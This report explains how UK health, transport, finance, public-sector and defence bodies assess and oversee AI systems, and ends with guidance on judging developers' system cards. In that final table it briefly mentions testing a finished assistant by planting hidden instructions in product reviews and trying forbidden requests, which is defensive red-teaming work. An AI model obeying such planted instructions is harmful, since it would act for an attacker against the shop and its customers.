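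Health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" both standards, although NHS England calls them mandatory. This means they must consider the standards and should have a good reason for departing from them. Parliament has since created powers to set standards that health bodies must comply with, in force since July 2025, and extended these to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers. Until then, a hospital that wants to hold a supplier to DCB0129 should put it in the contract.

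### A hazard log entry for a missing allergy

Suppose a group of GP surgeries wants an AI assistant to summarise 60,000 consultations a year. In about 1,800 of them, the patient will mention a drug allergy that is not yet on their record. If the summary omits it and the GP doesn't notice, another doctor may later prescribe that drug.

The surgeries ask actors to act out 500 consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy. The assistant leaves the allergy out of 10 summaries, or 2 per cent, a rate that would produce 36 omissions a year. Staff then show GPs 50 summaries with an allergy missing, and the GPs notice the omission in 40. At that rate, they would miss about seven of the 36 omissions a year.

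Omissions were more common when the actor spoke with a strong regional accent or as someone with English as a second language. These 100 test consultations accounted for 6 of the 10 omissions, a rate of 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for the other consultations. NHS England warns of this weakness and tells buyers to check that a product works for people with different accents.

Each organisation chooses its own scoring scheme. The surgeries use the five-by-five matrix from a safety case in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, in which a score of 1 is acceptable and scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

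| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A severe allergic reaction can kill, so the surgeries rate a single missed allergy as "major", the matrix's category for one death. The likelihood of harm is "medium", which the scheme defines as "possible". This gives a score of 3, an undesirable risk that the surgeries may accept only if reducing it further is impractical. An update that made the assistant drop every mention of penicillin should have its own entry, because it could kill several people, which the matrix rates as "catastrophic".

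Reducing the risk is quite practical. The surgeries add a box that the assistant cannot edit, where the GP must type any allergies before saving the note. They rate the likelihood as "low", but the score stays at 3. They then add a simple program that searches the transcript for drug names and words such as "allergic", and prompts the GP about any match missing from the box. With both safeguards, they rate the likelihood as "very low", and the score falls to 2. It can't reach 1 because safeguards on the notes don't make an allergic reaction less dangerous.

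| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary omits an allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible harm | A later prescriber gives the drug and the patient dies |
| Causes | Poor recording; an accent the system handles badly; an omission by the model; a hurried check by the GP |
| Score before new safeguards | Medium likelihood, major severity: 3 |
| New safeguards | Separate allergy box; automatic search of the transcript |
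| Score after | Very low likelihood, major severity: 2 |
| Approval | Clinical safety officer approves the entry; a senior manager authorises use |
| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model, or an audit finds a missing allergy |

Testing alone doesn't justify the "very low" rating. When staff repeat the 500 consultations, every allergy reaches the record, but 500 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent, or about 11 patients a year. That is more than the seven the surgeries started with, so the test cannot show that the safeguards helped. The better argument is that two checks now have to fail before an allergy is missed, although both can fail together. If the microphone doesn't pick up the patient's words, the search won't find the allergy, and a GP who also missed them will leave the box empty.

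The surgeries' safety officer approves the log and the safety case, and their senior management decides whether to accept the residual risk. The supplier's officer signs a separate case under DCB0129. A GP who approves a summary confirms only that note and does not accept the product's risks for other clinicians' patients.

### The NHS rules on note-taking assistants

This assistant only summarises, so it is not a medical device, even though its mistakes could kill someone. Until July 2026, suppliers had to register such products with the MHRA as Class I devices before they could join the NHS list of suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The college objected to the change. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products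 they are not trained to assess.

The old requirement was a weak check before use, because makers of Class I devices certify their own products. The greater loss is in monitoring once the product is in use. The maker of a registered device must monitor it and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but the device rules put no such duty on the maker of a note-taking assistant that isn't classed as a medical device. If the same assistant leaves allergies out of patients' notes at 40 GP surgeries, each surgery may record its own incident without anyone seeing the pattern.

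NHS England's guidance partly fills the gap for organisations in England. It tells them to:

- appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and a DPIA, and obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case;
- have users review and approve every output before acting on it;
- limit pilots to four months, with no exemption from the other requirements;
- collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer;
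- agree with the supplier who is liable for what, since the NHS body may have to pay if a patient is harmed.

NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers. Each has provided evidence that it meets the criteria, but NHS England checks only that this evidence is complete. Local organisations make all assurance and purchasing decisions. A small surgery may well mistake the registry for a list of approved products.

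Review by a doctor is also a weaker safeguard than the guidance implies. The GPs in the example missed one omission in five, even though they knew they were being tested. A missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one, especially at the end of a long clinic. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders, says the NHS is increasingly using the technology, so the number of unnoticed omissions will probably grow even if the products improve.

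### The national commission's findings

The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and its call for evidence received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of those respondents did not think the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so this is poor evidence of wider public opinion, but it does suggest that few of the people who work with the rules will defend them.

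The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most novel is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision, with tight limits on what it may do, and receive fuller authorisation once it had performed safely with real patients. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, a public source of safety information about each one, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

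The commission was also worried about manufacturers certifying their own products. Many AI products are in Class I solely on this basis, and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission concluded regulators know little about their risks and benefits as a result. The commission recommended a better classification system, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and contracts that divide the work of controlling risks between manufacturer and hospital. It said that without such contracts, frontline staff could end up fully responsible after deployment.

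L-plates would give regulators evidence from real use, which laboratory tests can't provide. But the first patients would bear more of the risk, and supervision takes staff time. A hospital short of radiologists will struggle to spare one to supervise an AI system. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at this scale.

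The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). But the staged authorisations and new fines remain proposals, and makers must still follow the 2002 regulations.

### Permission before a car may drive itself

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach to the device rules. Once its main provisions are in force, the Transport Secretary, not the maker, will decide whether a car can be put on the road as self-driving. To authorise a vehicle, the Transport Secretary must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road. The authorisation will state where and when it may do so, for example only on motorways in dry weather.

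Ministers must define "safely" in a statement of safety principles and lay it before Parliament. Under the Act, the statement must at least require self-driving vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain to be safer overall with them than without them. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

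The standard still allows some collisions. According to the Highway Code, a car at 20 miles an hour needs about 12 metres to stop, and it travels half of that before the driver brakes. If a child runs out 8 metres ahead, even a careful driver will probably hit the child, while a computer that reacts in a fifth of a second might just stop in time. A system that matched the careful driver would pass, unless ministers required more. But a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing school gates, and the developer has to show that its car would do the same.

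Road statistics cannot show before approval whether driverless cars are safe enough. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year in some 330 billion miles of driving, or about one death for every 200 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a developer would need them to drive about 600 million miles without a death. This would take 120 years for a fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year.

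A developer of driverless vehicles needs a safety case that combines evidence from simulations, track tests, and minor collisions and near misses on the road. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report was the basis for the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, recommended that applicants submit one. The weak point is usually the evidence that the simulator matches real streets. If simulated pedestrians never hesitate at the kerb and then change their minds, a million successful simulated crossings are little evidence that the vehicle will respond safely to real pedestrians who do.

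### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations and be able to keep the vehicle up to standard for as long as the authorisation lasts. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the entity answers to the regulator. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove, but must take over when the car signals them to with enough notice. If a journey has no such person, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle.

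The regulator will be able to fine the company, order it to fix a fault or compensate people, and suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The UK has no comparable powers or offences for frontier AI developers.

The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. They can enter premises and demand records. Like air accident investigators, their job is to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, not to assign blame. A mistake by a self-driving car matters more than one by a human driver, because every car with the same software is likely to repeat it.

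Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 ministers set a timetable under which small commercial pilots could start in spring 2026 and the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. Waymo, Google's sister company, and the British developer Wayve, working with Uber, announced plans for London. Operators of driverless taxi or bus services can apply for a passenger permit ahead of the main scheme, but they need the consent of the local licensing authority (Transport for London, in the capital). Companies may already test on public roads with a safety driver ready to take over.

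On that timetable, the main scheme cannot authorise any car before July 2027, and the detailed rules on evidence are still to come. Britain's strictest approval regime for AI is therefore also its least tested, and nobody yet knows how ministers will respond when a popular company submits a flawed safety case.

### How banks control their models

Banks were managing the risks of mathematical models long before language models existed, because a bad one can lose a great deal of money. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in a supervisory statement called SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 and has five principles:

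- keep a list of all models and rank them by risk;
- have the board and a named senior manager oversee them;
- develop, introduce and use them carefully;
- get people who did not build a model to validate it;
- limit or replace models that do not perform well enough.

Although SS1/23 is not a statute, a bank that ignored it could face action from its supervisor. It defines a model broadly enough to include AI systems that take in documents and produce text. It applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A small online lender may fall outside its scope while using the same AI on more vulnerable customers.

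Senior managers are also personally responsible for their areas. When a firm breaks the rules, regulators can fine the manager in charge or ban them from the industry if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system, which had locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. He had too easily accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's test results without question runs a similar risk.

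### Ranking and validating a lending assistant

Suppose a bank receives 30,000 personal loan applications a year. It builds an assistant on a supplier's general-purpose model to read payslips and bank statements, work out each applicant's income, and recommend whether to lend. A member of staff makes the decision.

The bank ranks the assistant by how much depends on it and how hard it is to understand. Thousands of people and perhaps £300 million of lending depend on it. The bank can't inspect the supplier's model or see its training data, and would have to test the model again if the supplier changed it. The assistant therefore belongs in the top tier, which gets the fullest validation. A lower tier would be enough if the assistant only drafted letters explaining decisions that staff had already made.

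The validators test the assistant on 600 old applications for which staff have confirmed the income by hand. It gets the income wrong by more than a tenth in 18 of them, or 3 per cent, a rate that would affect 900 applications a year. In 13 of the 18 it overstates the income, often by counting transfers between the customer's own accounts as wages. Overstatements matter most because they could lead the bank to lend people more than they can repay.

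They next test for discrimination by submitting 400 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. The recommendation differs within 20 pairs. In 14 of those, the applicant with a name common in one ethnic minority does worse, and in 6 the other applicant does. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12 per cent of the time, so the result suggests discrimination but doesn't prove it. The validators should run more pairs. They should also submit some applications twice unchanged, because a model that gives different recommendations for the same application is unfit to recommend loans, whatever the cause.

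Checking the recommendations against what happened later is harder, because the bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. If the assistant and the bank both wrongly refuse someone, the bank cannot tell from its records.

The PRA expects banks to hold a supplier's model to the same standard as their own. The bank cannot fully do that here, so it has to limit how the model is used. The validators approve the assistant only for extracting income figures, each linked to its source page, and they switch off the recommendations. Staff check every figure for loans near the limit of what the customer can afford. The bank also keeps its old process ready in case it has to withdraw the assistant.

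The head of lending would sign off on the assistant's use, and the senior manager for model risk would be accountable for the validation process. No regulator has to approve either decision. The PRA or the conduct regulator, the FCA, might never ask for the file, or might ask for it a year later.

### Live testing and the case for new rules

The FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones. The main one for the lending assistant is the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty applies to any technology, so the FCA does not have to rewrite it every year, but a firm has to decide for itself whether 900 wrong income figures are too many.

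The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme lets firms that are ready to use a system with real customers test it with support from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. The first group, which the FCA announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The scheme resembles the health commission's L-plates, but it is voluntary, and it does not certify products. Careful firms are also likely to be the ones that apply, so the FCA may learn less about the lenders that most need watching.

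In January 2026 the FCA asked one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, to review how AI could change retail financial services up to 2030 and beyond. The Mills Review's call for views covered consumers, competition and the regulator's own role, including what happens when AI agents choose and buy financial products for people. Mills was to report to the FCA's board that summer. The review makes recommendations, so firms' duties stay the same until the FCA changes its rules.

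In a report the same month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers must understand about the AI systems they are responsible for. It also called for stress tests of how firms would cope with an AI-driven market shock.

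The committee's other main concern was that many firms depend on the same few technology companies. Since January 2025, regulators have had powers over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. These powers apply only to companies that the Treasury designates, and it had designated none when the committee reported.

The Treasury was right to reply that existing rules already cover AI risks, and the lending example shows how much a well-run bank can do with them. But the rules still leave the uncertainty the committee complained about. Two honest banks could read the same rules, find the same 3 per cent error rate, and make opposite decisions about whether to launch. A bank validating a model also cannot tell from its own tests whether ten others rely on the same model and would all make the same mistake at the same time.

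### The three sectors compared

| | Health care | Driverless vehicles | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be satisfied? | An approved body for Class IIa devices and above; the maker for Class I; the NHS organisation for the IT it uses | The Transport Secretary | The bank's own validators and senior managers |
| Before or after use begins? | Before, but often without an outside check | Before | Inside the bank, before; regulators, mostly after |
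| What the law requires | Compliance with the device regulations, including incident reports, if the product is a device | Authorisation under the 2024 Act, once its main scheme is in force | Good outcomes for customers; reasonable steps by senior managers |
| What official standards and guidance add | DCB0129 and DCB0160, which NHS bodies must have regard to; rules on note-takers | A code of practice for trials with a safety driver | SS1/23, for banks within its scope |
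| What is only proposed | Staged authorisation, continuous monitoring, new fines | Detailed rules on the evidence for authorisation | The Treasury Committee's AI stress tests |
| Who looks into a failure? | The MHRA for devices; otherwise mainly the local NHS organisation | Statutory inspectors, once the scheme is running | The FCA and PRA |

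## How public bodies assess the AI they use

Public bodies such as benefits offices and police forces check most of their own AI systems, under a mixture of law, government policy and advice. No outside body has to approve these systems. Unlike most private companies, public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect equality between groups of people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached this duty in its use of facial recognition.

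### The steps before launch

The main guide for central government is the AI Playbook (UK government, February 2025). Its ten principles mix "must" with "should", and most of the "musts" refer to rules that exist elsewhere, such as the government's Cyber Security Standard. But the Playbook says departments' AI systems must "generate a positive impact on stakeholders and civil society at large". No statute requires this, and it would be hard to test. An assessor should trace each "must" to its source before calling something a breach.

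| Step | Standing | Who runs or enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Name a senior owner | Advice, though the transparency record asks for one | The department |
| Show that the task needs AI, and take legal advice | Advice | The department |
| Consider the effects on equality | Law | Equality and Human Rights Commission; courts |
| Carry out a DPIA where people face a likely high risk | Law | ICO |
| Get approval for the spending | Mandatory policy for central government | Government Digital Service, with the Treasury |
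| Meet government cyber security standards | Mandatory policy for central government | The department, with NCSC advice |
| Test the system, and plan how to monitor it | Advice, but the equality duty can make some tests necessary | The department |
| Publish a transparency record | Mandatory policy for central government, recommended elsewhere | Government Digital Service |

The July 2026 reorganisation has made the last column less certain, because AI adoption and the Government Digital Service now belong to different departments. The Cabinet Office fact sheet does not assign the Playbook or the transparency standard to either department. Copies of the Playbook from before April 2026 may also be out of date, since the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* lists a planned update to the section on buying AI for that month.

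Spending approval is a fairly weak check on transparency, although it ought to be the strongest internal check because a department that fails it may not get the money. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments with higher-risk spending requests must explain how they are meeting the commitment to publish a record. A department that isn't meeting it must give reasons, but its request is not automatically rejected.

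The Playbook advises departments to test a product fully before launch, check it regularly afterwards and let users report problems to a human. It recommends a documented process for escalating concerns and an AI or programme review board. It sets no limit on errors. A board can spread responsibility thinly among its members, so one person should formally accept the residual risk. The permanent secretary answers to Parliament for a department's spending, but is unlikely to know the error rate of a single tool.

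### What South Wales Police had not checked

The equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty also applies to private companies when they carry out public functions. It concerns how a body reaches a decision, so one that has properly considered the effects may still go ahead.

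Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras probably scanned his face twice in Cardiff, once while shopping and once at a protest. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of several hundred people. It could scan 50 faces a second and may have scanned 500,000 over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

The force had not been careless. It had written a DPIA and an equality assessment. It deleted the biometric data of people who didn't match, and an officer looked at every match before anyone approached the person. The High Court thought this was enough. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed on three points:

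- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- The DPIA wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe the right to private life, so it did not properly assess the risks to that right.
- The force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities.

The equality assessment had missed indirect discrimination, in which a practice applied equally to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. The manufacturer withheld its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but a public body cannot delegate its equality duty, and a supplier's refusal to share information does not discharge it. The officer's check did not discharge it either, because people also make mistakes when they compare faces.

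The force offered figures on the sex and ethnicity of the people its system had matched, but these couldn't be used to compare error rates between groups because it had deleted the data on everyone else. For example, if the system falsely matched ten women and ten men, but three times as many men as women had walked past the camera, the error rate for women would be three times as high.

The force acted unlawfully because it had not made reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was biased, and the force would still have acted unlawfully if the software had later turned out to be fair.

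In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police. It found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the setting the forces used, but black people were falsely matched more often at more permissive settings. A different system, which police use to search stored photographs, did much worse in tests the Home Office disclosed in December 2025. At one setting, its false match rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. Public bodies therefore have to record the setting as well as the product in an equality assessment, and reopen the assessment if an operator changes the setting.

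The Home Office consulted on a facial recognition law between December 2025 and February 2026. The police currently rely on their general common law powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law, and on professional guidance. The proposed law would set out when forces may use the technology, with stricter conditions for more intrusive uses, and create an oversight body that could set standards on accuracy and bias. The statutory conditions would deal with the first fault in *Bridges*. The third fault was a failure to ask whether the software was biased, and the new body could require the software to meet a bias standard. Until Parliament passes the law, each force has to set its own conditions and check for bias itself. The equality duty would still apply afterwards.

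### 400 people in one group and 600 in another

A department tests a tool that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. The tool wrongly flags 400 of 10,000 honest claimants (4 per cent) in one ethnic group and 600 of 10,000 (6 per cent) in another.

If the tool had the same error rate for both groups, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion tests, so the gap is almost certainly real. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. In a test with only 100 people in each group, the same percentages would mean four wrong flags against six, and chance alone would produce a difference of two or more over half the time.

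The department also has to know which claimants were honest. If it investigates only the claims the tool flags, it learns nothing about the rest, so it needs to investigate a random sample of all claims. This is expensive, but without it the department cannot properly calculate the 4 and 6 per cent.

The gap does not prove unlawful discrimination, because a practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful if the department can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, so the argument will be about proportionality, which depends on what happens to the 600. If staff clear a flagged claim within an hour, the claimant may never notice, but a three-week delay in payment will cause some of them to miss their rent.

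Nor does the gap show that the tool looks worse on every measure. Say there are also 200 fraudulent claimants in the first group and 500 in the second, and the tool catches 60 per cent of each:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants flagged | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 600 of 10,000 (6%) |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 120 of 520 (23%) | 300 of 900 (33%) |

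Honest people in the second group are more likely to face a check, but a flag in that group is also more likely to be right. Someone defending the tool could publish only the bottom row. When groups have different rates of fraud, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise all these measures, so the department has to choose which matters most and explain why. The error rate among honest claimants seems the right measure to start with for a system that can delay people's money.

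Staff then look for the cause. Perhaps the tool treats frequent changes of address as suspicious, and people in the second group rent more often. Staff remove that factor and repeat the test. The tool now flags 410 honest claimants in the first group and 470 in the second, and catches 405 frauds instead of 420. The change spares 120 honest people but misses 15 more frauds. Unless those 15 frauds are very large, a department that knew this would struggle to show that keeping the original version was proportionate.

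Using a separate cut-off score for each ethnic group would also close the gap, but it would treat people differently because of their ethnicity. That is direct discrimination, which the law does not normally allow, even when the motive is good.

The department must consider these results before it decides to launch, and it should record what it considered at the time because a court will look for evidence from then. The duty continues after launch. A new version of the model or a change in who claims could reopen the gap, so the department should also repeat the test on a fixed date.

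### The welfare department's fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that new claimants can take while they wait for their first payment. In February 2024 officials carried out a fairness analysis of the tool, which became public that December after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request.

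The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", according to the Guardian. The model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP nevertheless concluded that the tool raised no immediate concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment, partly because a member of staff always makes the final decision on a claim.

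Human review does not make the selection fairer, because the model flags people for checks before staff decide whether their claims are fraudulent. In the worked example, the gap would be the same even if staff cleared all 600 honest people in the second group. Human review does reduce the harm from each wrong flag, which is relevant to proportionality.

DWP's analysis also did not test for differences by race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy. One reason may be missing data. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had reported in 2023 that DWP had limited ability to test for unfair effects, partly because many claimants skip the optional questions about themselves. After *Bridges*, missing data is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a survey of a random sample, rather than to stop testing.

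DWP redacted the details that would show which age groups or nationalities fared worse, because officials feared that fraudsters could use them. Hiding the factors and cut-off scores seems reasonable, but an error rate for the over-60s seems less likely to help anyone commit fraud. Without such figures, outsiders know that a gap exists but can't judge how large it is.

The department did the analysis, unlike South Wales Police in 2017. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, had pressed the department to report to Parliament every year on how its data analytics affect protected groups and vulnerable claimants.

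### How many tools have a public record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for telling the public about the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer part that covers the tool's owner, supplier and data, the role of humans in decisions, and the risks and safeguards. A record is compulsory only for tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or deal directly with the public. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives as examples a score that helps determine eligibility for benefits and a chatbot on a council's website. Software that summarises the minutes of internal meetings would not normally need a record.

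The government announced in February 2024 that the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) would become mandatory and began introducing it in phases that March. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published in December, sets out which organisations and tools the standard covers. The requirement is a rule the government set for itself, and nobody can fine a department for a missing record.

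Public bodies were slow to publish records of their automated tools. In December 2024 the Guardian counted nine records on the official register, while an independent count had found at least 55 such tools across public authorities. The Public Accounts Committee put the number of records at 33 in January 2025 and criticised the lack of progress. In an autumn 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, 32 of 87 government bodies had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes.

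These figures point to a serious shortfall but do not give a compliance rate. The 55 tools include some from bodies that don't have to publish records, and the audit office counted internal uses of AI that don't need one. The counts are also almost two years old, and departments have published more records since. According to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), each organisation had to map all its tools within the policy's scope. That list would be a better denominator, so an auditor should ask a department for it and check each tool against the register.

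Councils, the NHS and the police can publish records voluntarily. Camden Council did so for a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent, so that staff can offer help. Police forces had produced only two records by the time of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2024 *Response* to an information request, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from the West Midlands. The *Response* confirmed that the standard was not mandatory for police. A force therefore does not have to publish details of a system that scans faces in a shopping street, even though a government department must do so for an eligibility score.

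A record is also only the public body's own account, and it can show that an equality assessment exists but not that it was done well. Its main use is to help journalists, charities and claimants' lawyers work out what to request next, which is how the DWP analysis came to light.

### Frontier models in government cyber defence

In 2026 the government ran two pilots that used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. The Cabinet Office said in October that the pilots had helped identify and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that it would extend the programme.

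The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot, which is the better documented. Staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan government code with help from AISI and the NCSC. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding before staff costs. They fixed every critical weakness and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

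One flaw in the code behind an important digital service let a stranger post a specially written comment on a proposed change and have an automated process run part of it as a command. An attacker might have used this to steal access keys and then alter the code.

The main risk decision was to scan only public code. Departments had already checked this code for secrets before publishing it, so they could send it to the companies that run the models with little further review. Staff also decided how to act on the results. One team used six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's conclusions. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after detecting a backup mechanism. A person still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms.

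The teams found that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it. They got the best results by giving models small, well-defined tasks within a structured process. Agents produced possible findings much faster than people could confirm them, and a badly planned run wasted tokens and overwhelmed the security staff with reports. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar two-week exercise on the institute's own systems, where it took experienced engineers to pick out the important reports.

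The figure of "over 1,000 found and fixed" probably includes many minor flaws, because existing safeguards already covered some of the 407 findings and departments prioritised critical and high-risk flaws that someone could exploit. The centre's account gives no false alarm rate and no estimate of how many flaws the models missed. The teams could estimate the number missed by having two of them scan the same code separately. If one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the total is roughly 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

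On 1 December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported a larger total of security flaws across 18 departments. *英国政府用AI对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出1300多个安全漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed the exact figure, 1,352, and the name Project Dromos. It also cited experts who doubt that occasional scans can keep up with attackers who search constantly.

The planned second phase of the first pilot will include private code, so the original reason for considering the work low-risk will no longer apply. Departments will need the model's supplier to answer the same questions about storage and access as it would for personal data. They will also hold lists of unrepaired flaws in systems the public cannot inspect, and those lists would be very valuable to attackers.

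### Who answers for military AI

The Ministry of Defence published its own AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets rules for the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. Staff must follow its directions even though it is not an Act of Parliament, and the ministry can bind suppliers to them by contract.

JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. They cover the effects on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. The policy applies from early research until a system leaves service. Each major part of defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that organisation applies the principles. Project teams assess the ethical risks. Work with a higher risk rating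 needs approval from someone more senior, and the most serious cases go to ministers.

The same technology can therefore need very different levels of approval. Fairly junior managers could approve a model that predicts when a helicopter gearbox will wear out. A similar model that picks out vehicles in drone footage for possible attack would need approval from someone much more senior, even if its error rate were lower.

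International law also requires the UK to review new weapons, whatever the ministry's own policy says. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the UK must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. British policy adds that people must have "context-appropriate" involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but leaves much of the judgment about what is appropriate to whoever writes the assessment.

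The tests of meaningful human review in civilian decisions are just as useful for military systems, since a commander with four seconds to approve each target cannot check the footage. An assessor could first ask how often operators rejected the system's recommendation in exercises. Much of the evidence will be secret, so only people inside government will be able to ask this about most military systems.

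## Judging evidence from suppliers and independent auditors

The appliance shop from the first section is responsible for an assistant whose model it cannot inspect. Many organisations are in the same position, because most buy AI rather than build it, as the trade body techUK notes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The shop can read what the supplier publishes, run its own tests and look for an outside audit. No general UK law requires a deployer to commission an audit or a developer to publish its test results.

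### Reading a system card

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found. The shop adds its own instructions, product pages and tools to the model, so it has to consider whether each claim in the card is still true of the finished assistant. The claims below are typical.

| Claim in the system card | Does it carry over to the shop? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge to help make a biological weapon | Mostly, because it describes the model itself | Check the version, and ask again if anyone trains the model further |
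| It refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests | Partly; new instructions, tools and languages can change the rate | Try forbidden requests on the finished assistant |
| It resists 99 per cent of hidden instructions | Only as a rough comparison between models | Plant instructions in the shop's own product reviews |
| It answers 92 per cent of benchmark questions correctly | No; the shop's customers ask about guarantees and deliveries | Test it on real customer questions |
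| Outside experts tested it before release | Only for the version and risks they tested | Ask who they were, what access they had and what they found |

Bad results are usually more likely than good ones to apply to the shop's own use of a model, because a good result may depend on conditions that the shop does not share. If a developer found that its model sometimes invents facts, the shop should expect the same until its own tests show otherwise.

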